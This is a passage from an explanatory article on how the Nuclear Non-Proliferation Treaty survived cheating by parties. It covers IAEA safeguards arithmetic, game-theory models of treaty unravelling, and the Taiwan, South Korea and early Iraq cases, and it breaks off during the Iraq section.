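# How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived noncompliance by individual parties

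## What the treaty requires, and why one cheater was expected to end it

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it in July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Lawyers still argue over whether that withdrawal was valid. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have not joined.

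Since 1991, inspectors and foreign intelligence services have caught several parties cheating on the treaty through secret nuclear work, including Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. The treaty still has about 190 parties as of December 2026, although the unresolved dispute over Iran could change that. According to a standard argument from the theory of cooperation, the first of these cases should have ended the treaty. In this argument, each party gives up a powerful weapon because the others do too, so once one cheats, the rest lose their reason to hold back.

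### Who promised what

The treaty has eleven articles, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes online as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties qualify: the United States, Russia (which took the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China. Any other state must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons.

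The main duties and rights are these:

- Under Article I, the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them.
- Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, the non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the accounting, inspections and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Every party also promises not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless safeguards cover the material.
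- Under Article IV, all parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and promise to share equipment and knowledge for it.
- Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.
- Under Article X, the withdrawal clause, any party may leave on three months' notice.

The bargain is lopsided. Of the 191 parties, 186 agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors check whether the 186 are complying with Article II, but the promise to negotiate, in Article VI, has neither inspectors nor a deadline. In return for forgoing the weapon, the 186 got access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours had forgone it too. For a state in a dangerous region, that assurance was probably worth more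 than either of the other two.

The treaty also allows a party to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the two usual ways of getting bomb material, as long as the purpose is peaceful. A party may also take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that involves no explosion, such as submarine fuel, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. A party can therefore come quite close to a weapon without violating the treaty, and to tell whether it has violated it, outsiders must find out where its nuclear material is and what it is for.

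No article makes one party's duties depend on another's compliance. The treaty contains no penalty for a breach and creates no court or committee to rule on one. Under Article X, however, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are, but it alone judges whether they justify withdrawal. A neighbour's secret bomb programme would be a very clear case, so one breach could lawfully lead to a series of withdrawals. The treaty also called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or only for fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to continue it indefinitely, so withdrawal is now the only way out.

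### What the inspectors count

The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must sign its own safeguards agreement with the agency, modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which has 116 paragraphs. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still lack an agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states only offer some of their sites for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, for 2024, the IAEA could vouch for their material only in "selected facilities".

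A state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. It then keeps running accounts and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare the books with the reports, count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. At the end of an accounting period, they compare the books with the material physically there. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the two never match exactly because every measurement has some error. The difference is called "material unaccounted for."

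How big a gap matters? Under the model agreement, the aim is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". A diversion is the removal of material from peaceful use for weapons or for "purposes unknown", and those last two words spare the IAEA from having to prove that a bomb was the goal. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which nobody can exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The values are:

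- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of that isotope;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. "Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research group, the IAEA's standing advisory group on safeguards proposed the numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines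 for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they sample. The glossary's formula for the number of items to check is N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in the store, D is the number a cheat would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the highest chance of missing every emptied item that the inspectors will accept. In a store of 100 identical containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a cheat who wants 8 kg must empty four. The inspectors must check 16 containers for a 50% chance of finding at least one empty one, and 44 for a 90% chance.

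A second kind of error, the false alarm, bears more directly on the treaty's survival. Suppose that measurement errors at a plant have a standard deviation of 4 kg over an accounting period, and that someone removes 8 kg. If the IAEA treats any gap above two standard deviations as suspicious, it will catch the theft half the time, but it will also suspect a plant where nothing was taken in about one period out of 22. If it waits for three standard deviations, false alarms drop to about one in 370, but its chance of catching the theft drops to 16%. Better instruments improve both figures, but with the same instruments, fewer false alarms mean more missed thefts. The glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate for a single statistical test.

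These checks test whether a state's declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. A state could account for every gram at its declared plants and run another plant in secret. The IAEA's duty covers both correctness and completeness, since the model agreement extends to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, but completeness is much harder to verify. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, former IAEA safeguards head Olli Heinonen writes that finding a clandestine site usually takes intelligence capabilities the IAEA lacks, so it relies on satellite pictures, open publications and tips from governments. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement in force in 144 states, gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

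### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

If the inspectors do find something wrong, the case can go through six stages.

1. Inspectors notice a discrepancy. The operator's records do not match what they see, for example, or a camera has filmed something unexplained.
2. If a significant quantity is at stake, the discrepancy becomes a possible anomaly, and inspectors report it to the Director General, who heads the IAEA. Refusing access counts as an anomaly too, as do traces of unreported material or satellite pictures of what may be an unreported plant. The state gets a chance to explain.
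3. If its explanations fail, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit.
4. The Board can call for any step that it considers "essential and urgent", such as letting inspectors into a building. It can also make a noncompliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its safeguards agreement, and call on the state to put things right.
5. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council. This is the referral.
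6. The Security Council decides what to do, which may be nothing. Each of its five permanent members has a veto, and they are the same five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

Analysts disagree about how much choice the Board has between the fourth stage and the fifth. The Statute of the IAEA, its founding charter, provides that inspectors "shall report" noncompliance to the Director General, who "shall" pass the report to the Board, which "shall report" it to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as clear and automatic in theory, because "shall" makes each step a legal duty. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation also holds that the Board must report (VCDNP 2022). Under the model safeguards agreement, however, if the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion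 has taken place, it "may" make the same reports, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. UNIDIR concludes from this softer wording that reporting is in practice at the Board's discretion.

One can reconcile the two texts because they cover different situations. The Statute applies once the Board has found noncompliance, and the model agreement applies when the Board only lacks assurance. Even on that reading, the Board has wide discretion, because nothing obliges it to find noncompliance. It has also delayed referral after making a finding. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, but The Express Tribune (2026) reported that it did not pass the separate resolution needed to send the breach to the Security Council until September 2026. The Board can also notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence, and the Arms Control Association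 notes that a 2005 resolution on Iran invoked this ground alongside noncompliance.

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, reviewed the cases up to that year and found none that had followed the path in the Statute. He does not think tighter definitions would help much, because the hard cases are ambiguous and the governments that decide them have different interests and allegiances. The number of cases also depends on what is counted. VCDNP counts six cases of noncompliance, while UNIDIR counts eight breaches that reached the Board. The Board sent six of those eight to the Security Council, two of them for information only.

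An IAEA finding of noncompliance means that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA is not an organ of the NPT and has no authority to rule that a state has broken Article II. Its inspectors can report a diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically stop it. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for equipment back, and the member states can suspend a persistent offender's privileges by a two-thirds vote. Heavier penalties have to come from other states.

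### Why a single breach looked fatal

The treaty sets no penalty for cheating, and the IAEA has only weak ones. One explanation for why parties comply anyway is that a cheater risks losing the other parties' restraint. Game theorists analyse deals of this kind as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice year after year and can respond to what happened before.

Suppose that each year every party either holds back or starts a secret weapons programme. While all hold back, each gets a benefit c a year, mostly from not having to fear its neighbours' bombs. A party that cheats while the rest hold back gets a larger benefit, d, for one year. The others then find out and stop complying too, and every party gets p in each later year. p is lower than c because a world of many nuclear powers is more dangerous and more expensive. Each party values next year's benefits at a fraction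 δ of this year's.

Holding back for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d now and p in every later year, or d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), rearrange, and restraint pays as long as

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

If cheating is worth twice as much as restraint and collapse is worth nothing (d = 2c, p = 0), a party will comply only if it values next year at least half as much as this year (δ ≥ 0.5). If cheating is worth ten times as much, δ must be at least 0.9. In this model, only the threat of general collapse deters cheating, so the worse the collapse would be, the easier the agreement is to sustain. The number of parties does not appear in the inequality, so by this reasoning an agreement among 190 states is exactly as stable as one between two.

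That changes if the parties can make mistakes. Suppose nobody ever cheats, but each party has a 1% chance every year of appearing to, through a bad measurement, a misread satellite picture or a clumsy refusal to let inspectors in. Suppose too that the others cannot tell a false alarm from cheating and stop complying after any alarm. The chance of a year without an alarm is 0.99 for one party and 0.99^n for n parties. With p = 0 and δ = 0.95, restraint is then worth c/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99^n) to each party.

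| Parties | Chance of a false alarm in a given year | Average wait for the first | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50 years | 14.5c |
| 10 | 10% | about 10 years | 7.1c |
| 30 | 26% | about 4 years | 3.4c |
| 190 | 85% | about 14 months | 1.2c |

With no false alarms, the value would be 20c for any number of parties. The last column also gives the largest one-time gain from cheating that the threat of collapse can deter. With two parties, the threat deters a gain worth fourteen years of restraint. With 190, a party that would gain about a fifth more than c by cheating should cheat, since it expects the agreement to collapse within a year or two anyway. An agreement unravels in this way when one party's breach, real or only suspected, leads the others to stop complying.

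Economists and political scientists developed parts of this argument in the 1980s. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has secretly oversold, or only that demand is weak. The firms must respond with a temporary price war in either case, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Price wars therefore break out even when every firm has kept its word. Kenneth Oye, in the volume *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), argued that reciprocity becomes less effective as the number of states grows, because a state that answers one cheater by cheating itself also hurts every state that complied. Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee (1987) found that, when monitoring is imperfect, cooperation that rests only on each member's conditional restraint becomes harder to sustain as the group grows.

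The 85% rests on a false-alarm rate of 1% a year, which is an assumption chosen for illustration. The glossary's 1% refers to one statistical test, and a failed test leads to questions for the state long before any other government hears of it, which lowers the true rate. Governments also act on their own intelligence, which produces false alarms too and raises the rate. The direction of the result does not depend on the exact figure. For 190 parties to do as well as two parties with a 1% rate, each would have to set off a false alarm no more than about once in 9,500 years. Arguably, most of the 190 have no means of building a bomb and only the capable states matter. If there are 30 of those, restraint is worth 3.4c, which is better but still not much. Real breaches count as well, and a rule of stopping after any breach would have ended the treaty in July 1991, when the Board made its finding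 against Iraq.

The collective threat is the weaker part of the argument. All the law-abiding parties are worse off after a collapse, so they have every reason to overlook a violation and keep complying, and a cheater who foresees this has little to fear. Green and Porter's firms avoid this problem by competing for a limited time and then returning to the deal. If the treaty's 190 parties suspended their restraint for five years after each alarm and then resumed it, restraint would be worth 4.3c instead of 1.2c, but they would be complying only about a fifth of the time. A cartel can also raise its prices again in a week, while a state that has spent five years building a bomb will not give it up just because the suspension has ended.

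Unravelling can also happen without anyone carrying out a threat, because a state may abandon restraint simply to protect itself. If one country builds a bomb, restraint becomes more dangerous for the country next door, which may build one too and so put its own neighbours in the same position. Each step makes sense for the state that takes it. A cheater who goes undetected for years does different damage, because every other party learns that a clean inspection report is less reliable than it had thought. Either way, the spread of non-compliance depends on how much the particular state that cheated affects each party's safety. The simple model omits this because it uses the same c for every party.

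### The targeted response

The alternative is a targeted response, which penalizes only the state that cheated while the others go on complying.

The arithmetic changes a good deal. Suppose that the cheater goes on getting d every year, since nobody else has changed course, but that from the second year on it also pays a penalty F each year, in sanctions or something worse. Spread evenly over the years, cheating is then worth d − δF against c for restraint, and restraint pays if

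F ≥ (d − c)/δ.

With d = 2c and δ = 0.95, the penalty has to be a little more than c a year. A false alarm now harms only the party that set it off. If a wrongly accused party bears the penalty for one year and then clears its name, a 1% alarm rate lowers the yearly value of restraint by about 1%. Restraint is then worth a discounted total of about 19.8c to each party, whether the agreement has two parties or 190.

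Bendor and Mookherjee similarly argued that a centre that can reward or penalise members one by one may hold together a group that is too large for conditional restraint. The NPT has no such centre. The IAEA can name a cheater, but a targeted response also needs F, which has to come from states willing to bear the burden. States that impose sanctions lose trade and diplomatic favours, and military force requires a greater sacrifice, while every party benefits from deterring the next cheater, including those that did nothing. In practice a core of enforcers, a few powerful states, has to bear most of the burden, and its members have to agree with one another. When the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported 23 votes in favour, eight abstentions and three against. Two of the votes against came from Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions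 the Council might consider.

A targeted response also needs the other parties to have their own reasons to stay, because penalising the cheater does not remove its bomb. That may matter little to a state on another continent, but a neighbour now gains less from restraint and more from a bomb of its own, so the penalty that used to deter it may no longer be enough. Unless the enforcers raise that penalty, or somebody makes restraint safer for the neighbour, for instance by promising to defend it, the neighbour has a good reason to withdraw under Article X. The remaining parties would then have to worry about that state's neighbours.

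## The 1960s to the 1980s: forecasts of rapid spread, and breaches handled in private

Governments expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly long before any party broke the treaty. On 21 March 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked the US president, John F. Kennedy, whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb.

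### The forecast and the count

Five weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a memorandum on how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a test ban. Such estimates dealt largely with which countries had the reactors, engineers and money to build a bomb within a decade or so. American analysts were fairly good at judging this. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2018), a study of how Washington handled secret nuclear programmes, reports that in 1961 they expected Israel to have a weapon by 1966 or 1967, and that by 1969 they had concluded it had one. The analysts were much worse at predicting which capable states would build a bomb. In 1974 they thought Argentina would be able to build one by the early 1980s and South Korea by 1980, but neither country ever built one.

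Officials who feared rapid spread usually expected it to pass from neighbour to neighbour. In the mid-1960s the State Department thought a declared Indian bomb would make Japanese and Israeli bombs more likely and might start pressure for one in West Germany. A decade later, when South Korea wanted to buy a plutonium separation plant, Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff described the sequence they expected in a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Everyone would assume that Seoul was working on a weapon, North Korea would press its allies for a similar capability, and China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory. In this account, the plant alone would be enough to start an unravelling through self-protection.

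China tested a bomb in 1964. Kennedy had feared that there would be ten nuclear states by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India. A count based on official announcements would have been lower, because Israel had announced nothing and India denied having a weapon. Pakistan and South Africa brought the total to nine in the 1980s. The total is also nine today, because South Africa dismantled its bombs and North Korea built some.

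The domino prediction came true in one part of Asia. India wanted a deterrent against China, although Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's domestic troubles probably had more to do with the timing of its test. Pakistan was then determined not to leave India with a monopoly. Taiwan also began work on a weapon because of China. But Japan, Sweden, West Germany and Egypt, all of which worried Washington at some point, never built one.

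Kennedy gave those numbers as a warning of what could happen if the test-ban talks failed, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer and on the NPT in 1968. The low count alone doesn't establish whether these measures worked or fewer states wanted the bomb than he thought. India, Pakistan and South Africa, the three states that acquired a nuclear explosive between 1970 and 1990, were all outside the treaty at the time.

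### India's test and the turn to suppliers

India set off an underground nuclear explosion in May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had never signed the treaty, so the test did not violate it. A party could not have used the same excuse, because Article II covers every nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

Washington reacted mildly in public. In the online appendix to their article, Carnegie and Carson describe how American officials expressed dismay to Gandhi in private, told the embassy in New Delhi to keep a "low-key" tone with reporters, and let new economic aid and debt relief go ahead. The government also kept to itself its intelligence analysts' conclusion that India would go on to make weapons in secret. In a 1985 internal review, officials explained that ambiguity had helped because, as long as nobody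 treated India as a nuclear power, the treaty's members could "pretend nothing has happened" and avoid a divisive argument over how to repair the rule.

Changes to the export trade lasted longer. In 1975 seven exporters of nuclear technology (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell a list of sensitive items only under safeguards and only to buyers that promised not to make nuclear explosives, and to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The IAEA published their guidelines in 1978. The group's great advantage over the treaty was that it included France, which did not join the NPT until 1992. In the mid-1970s French firms were arranging to sell plutonium separation plants to both Pakistan and South Korea.

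The US Congress penalised the buyers. The Symington amendment of 1976 required the United States to cut off most aid to countries that traded in enrichment equipment without full safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 extended the penalty to countries that traded in reprocessing equipment, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, or set off a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 added a power to stop nuclear exports. The political scientist Nicholas Miller later found statistical evidence that the threat of such penalties deterred states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes.

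The automatic penalties in these laws sometimes gave presidents a reason not to make the findings that would trigger them. In the 1980s, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and an official statement that Pakistan had a nuclear device would have ended American aid. According to Carnegie and Carson, the Reagan administration kept certifying that Pakistan had no such device long after it knew this was false.

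### Taiwan: three confrontations and a relapse

Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same model as the one that had produced India's plutonium. In 1972 American intelligence estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, that Taiwan meant to acquire the ability to build and test a device, and that a deliverable weapon was unlikely before 1978. The account of what followed comes largely from declassified cables that William Burr (2007) collected in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

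In 1973 the United States learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A visiting team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister assured them that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. By the summer of 1976 the State Department had what it considered conclusive evidence that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was secretly seeking the technology again. Ambassador Leonard Unger raised this with Premier Chiang Ching-kuo. Taiwan promised in writing to stop all activities relating to reprocessing, and Chiang's cabinet publicly renounced nuclear weapons a few days later.

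Within months the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm. American experts inspected it in January 1977, and soon afterwards someone who was probably an IAEA inspector told a US official that safeguards did not cover one exit from the reactor's fuel pond. Spent fuel could have been removed through it undetected, though nobody had found that any was. This time the United States demanded that Taiwan reorganise all its nuclear research. It told Taiwan to suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, end all work leading to material usable in weapons, and avoid any activity that the United States judged relevant to an explosive. Chiang gave way in April. Taiwan closed the laboratory that could handle plutonium and shut the reactor. The official explanation was "routine maintenance", and only a few people at the institute knew that this was a cover story.

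The United States confronted Taiwan a third time in 1978, over signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military research institute. Unger reported that he had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", then gave his most categorical promise yet that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons.

Taiwan could hardly refuse. It depended on the United States for reactor fuel, arms and protection against China, and the Americans openly threatened to cut off the fuel and hinted that they might withdraw the rest. Taiwan still did not keep its promises. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a book by two of its researchers, reports that Taiwan tried again in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able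 to produce weapons within three to six months, the longest the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Taiwan also began building a secret reprocessing plant.

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and an American informant, disappeared from Taiwan with his family in January 1988. The United States then insisted that Taiwan dismantle the secret installations and close the reactor permanently. Workers filled the unfinished plant with concrete. In March, *The World* (1988), a brief Los Angeles Times item based on a New York Times story, reported that Taiwan had halted work on a secret plant under American pressure. Taiwan continued to deny that it had planned to make nuclear weapons.

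The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that a strong ally can end a weapons programme without first solving the security problem behind it. Taiwan's conflict with China was indeed no closer to a settlement in 1988. But US pressure had already led Taiwan to make promises in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and the work kept resuming because the security problem remained. The military started again after the United States had dropped its defence treaty with Taiwan to recognise Beijing.

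Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970. According to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, it ceased to be a party after Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, but it agreed with the United States and the IAEA to keep to the treaty's terms. American officials wrote in 1977 that secret reprocessing would violate the spirit of the treaty and arguably the letter. The IAEA's Board of Governors never made a noncompliance finding, and inspectors still work in Taiwan under the three-way agreement.

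### South Korea: a party for twenty months of its programme

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea authorised work on nuclear weapons in late 1974. He reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Kissinger described in History News Network's *Secret South Korean Nuclear Weapons Program Created Anxiety in Washington in Mid-1970s*. Project 890, as the program was known, needed plutonium. Seoul was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a reactor from Canada, as The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) recounts.

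Park's American allies found his reason hard to dismiss. The United States was withdrawing from Vietnam and improving relations with China, so South Korea could no longer be sure of American protection. In June 1975 he told the Washington Post that his country would have to develop its own weapons if the American nuclear umbrella were gone. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*, a study of the negotiations among the supplier countries, quotes the remark.

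South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in April 1975, after the United States made its loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on ratification. Park's government then continued to pursue a bomb for about twenty months as a full party to the treaty.

When Seoul refused to cancel the French reprocessing plant, American officials proposed using financial pressure. Under a plan described in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, they would warn South Korea that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor. Washington also threatened to withhold some $225 million a year in military aid. Officials feared that the plant would undermine support in the United States for defending South Korea, which relied on about 40,000 American troops.

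The Americans also pressed the sellers. Canada, which had a reactor sale to protect, joined the pressure on Seoul, and France eventually let its contract lapse. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* treats their cooperation as essential. South Korea broke off the French negotiations in January 1976, and *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) dates the end of the project to that month, based on South Korean foreign ministry papers. According to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the weapons programme continued until Park suspended it that December. The two accounts are consistent if Park gave up the plant first and the rest of the project only under further pressure. South Korean scientists later carried out some undeclared experiments on a far smaller scale, which came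 to light in 2004.

The threat to reconsider the alliance could work only as long as the United States did not carry it out. Withdrawing US protection would have given Park the reason for a bomb that he had described to the Washington Post. Cutting off loans and military aid would have been a safer penalty, since it would have hurt South Korea without making it less secure against a nuclear attack.

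### Why an enforcer might keep quiet

Most writing on international agreements treats publicity as helpful, because members who know they will hear about cheating can trust the rules and join in punishing a cheater. Carnegie and Carson accept this but argue that publicity can also do harm in two ways. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns of many violations may conclude that breaking the rule brings less disgrace than it had thought. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a particular rival is building a weapon and wants one for its own defence. An enforcer that foresees either reaction may prefer to hide what it knows.

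The formal model has three countries. A may want a bomb, B is another member of the agreement, and E is the enforcer. E can see whether A cheats, but B can't. If A cheats, E either tells everyone or says nothing. If E tells, A can give in or carry on and take the punishment, whose size depends on E's leverage. B then decides whether to build its own bomb.

To illustrate B's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose B gets 3 points for each of the two states, A and B, that keeps the rules. Having its own bomb gives B 2 points, plus 2 more for defence if A also has one.

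| | A complies | A has a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| B complies | 6 | 3 |
| B builds a bomb | 5 | 4 |

B prefers to comply if it is sure A is complying and to build if it is sure A is not. If B believes A is cheating with probability r, complying is worth 6 − 3r to B and building is worth 5 − r, so B complies as long as r is below one half. Suppose A has cheated and no punishment E can impose will change its mind. If E reveals the cheating, B builds too and there are two new nuclear states. If E says nothing and r stays below one half, there is only one.

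In their model, the enforcer hides a violation when the cheater will not back down and another state would leave the agreement if it learned of the violation but would otherwise stay. If either condition fails, the enforcer makes the violation public. Hiding also requires that the other state be unsure what the cheater wants. If it knew the cheater's motives exactly, it could work out the violation for itself, and the enforcer would gain nothing by staying silent.

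To test this, Carnegie and Carson went through declassified American records on 13 cases of secret nuclear work, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately. They included states outside the NPT because American officials thought those programmes affected the treaty too. For each case, they asked whether officials expected the state to give in, whether officials expected other states to follow it, and what officials did with their information.

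| Did officials expect it to give in? | Did they see a high risk that others would follow? | Cases | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hid it |
| No | No | Argentina, Brazil | Made it public |
| Yes | Yes | Taiwan, South Korea, North Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Made it public |
| Yes | No | Libya, Algeria | Made it public |

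All 13 fit the prediction. The clearest evidence on motive concerns Israel. In September 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon. Kissinger had written that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Much as in the model, he reasoned that the United States could not take Israel's bomb away and could at most keep it from becoming an established fact to which Arab states would have to respond.

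A rival explanation is that Washington protected its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that it hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and exposed those of South Korea and Taiwan, which were. Their broad use of "exposed" weakens this reply. For South Korea and Taiwan, it means that Washington shared intelligence with other suppliers and leaked to newspapers, while officials avoided open criticism and confronted both governments in secret. One of the best-known press reports on Taiwan, in the Washington Post in August 1976, came from an interview with the IAEA's head of safeguards and apparently not from an American leak.

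"Hid" is also a broad term here. Everyone knew that India had exploded something, and Washington withheld only its opinion of the explosion's purpose. The New York Times reported on Israel's bomb in 1970. Under the study's definition, a case is hidden if the United States withheld information at any time after the violation began. That includes Pakistan, which Washington had openly punished before 1980, and South Africa, even though the United States took public credit in 1977 for preventing a South African test. The records are good evidence that officials feared a chain reaction and sometimes kept quiet because of it, but they cannot establish that Egypt or Japan would have built a bomb if the officials had spoken.

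### What secrecy costs

Carnegie and Carson also consider what happens when an enforcer uses this method repeatedly. B keeps picking up information from elsewhere, such as a rumour or a defector's story, and in the example above its suspicion of A gradually rises towards one half. Past that point, B no longer believes that silence means compliance and builds a bomb, and E cannot reassure it even if A is innocent. Hiding also makes cheating less risky for A, which can expect the enforcer to cover for it. An enforcer that hides the worst cases may therefore prevent more proliferation in the short run than one that reports everything, but in the long run it erodes the trust it relies on.

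A monitor that must report whatever it finds avoids this problem, and the IAEA comes closer to being one. If such a monitor is competent, its silence is reassuring, but before 1991 the IAEA could find little outside the sites that states declared. The paper suggests that fear of damage from past concealment may have been one reason governments later strengthened the agency.

The unravelling model assumes that every party hears of every breach and reacts to it. For most of this period the other parties heard little, so they had little to react to. Open punishment protects an agreement by reducing what a state gains from cheating, while concealment changes only what other states know, and Israel, India and Pakistan kept their weapons. In Taiwan and South Korea, the United States combined private knowledge with a private penalty, which it could do because both countries depended on it so heavily.

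It is less clear how much this secrecy protected the NPT itself, since four of the five programmes that Washington hid belonged to states outside the treaty. The exception was Iraq, a party since 1969. By late 1989 American intelligence agencies had told senior officials that Iraq was aggressively pursuing nuclear weapons, but the US government wanted better relations and more trade with Baghdad and said nothing in public. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

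## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: the first finding, the repaired inspections and a mistaken war

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. Until then the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites twice a year and had never accused it of anything. By July, inspectors had uncovered a weapons programme with some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, gave those figures in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). They thought Iraq was the first known case of a party using the treaty as cover for an all-out attempt to build a bomb. If one cheater is enough to make an agreement collapse, the NPT should have started to collapse that summer.

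### How Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Its declared nuclear facilities were at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and consisted mainly of two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), they took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors checked the nuclear material in them and reported nothing missing. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi physicists were developing machines to enrich uranium.

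The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, because safeguards applied only to declared material. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used that power anywhere. Davis and Kay found no record of any government requesting one in Iraq or offering evidence that would justify it. American intelligence agencies had warned their own government about Iraq by late 1989, but the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies and would probably have rejected such a tip.

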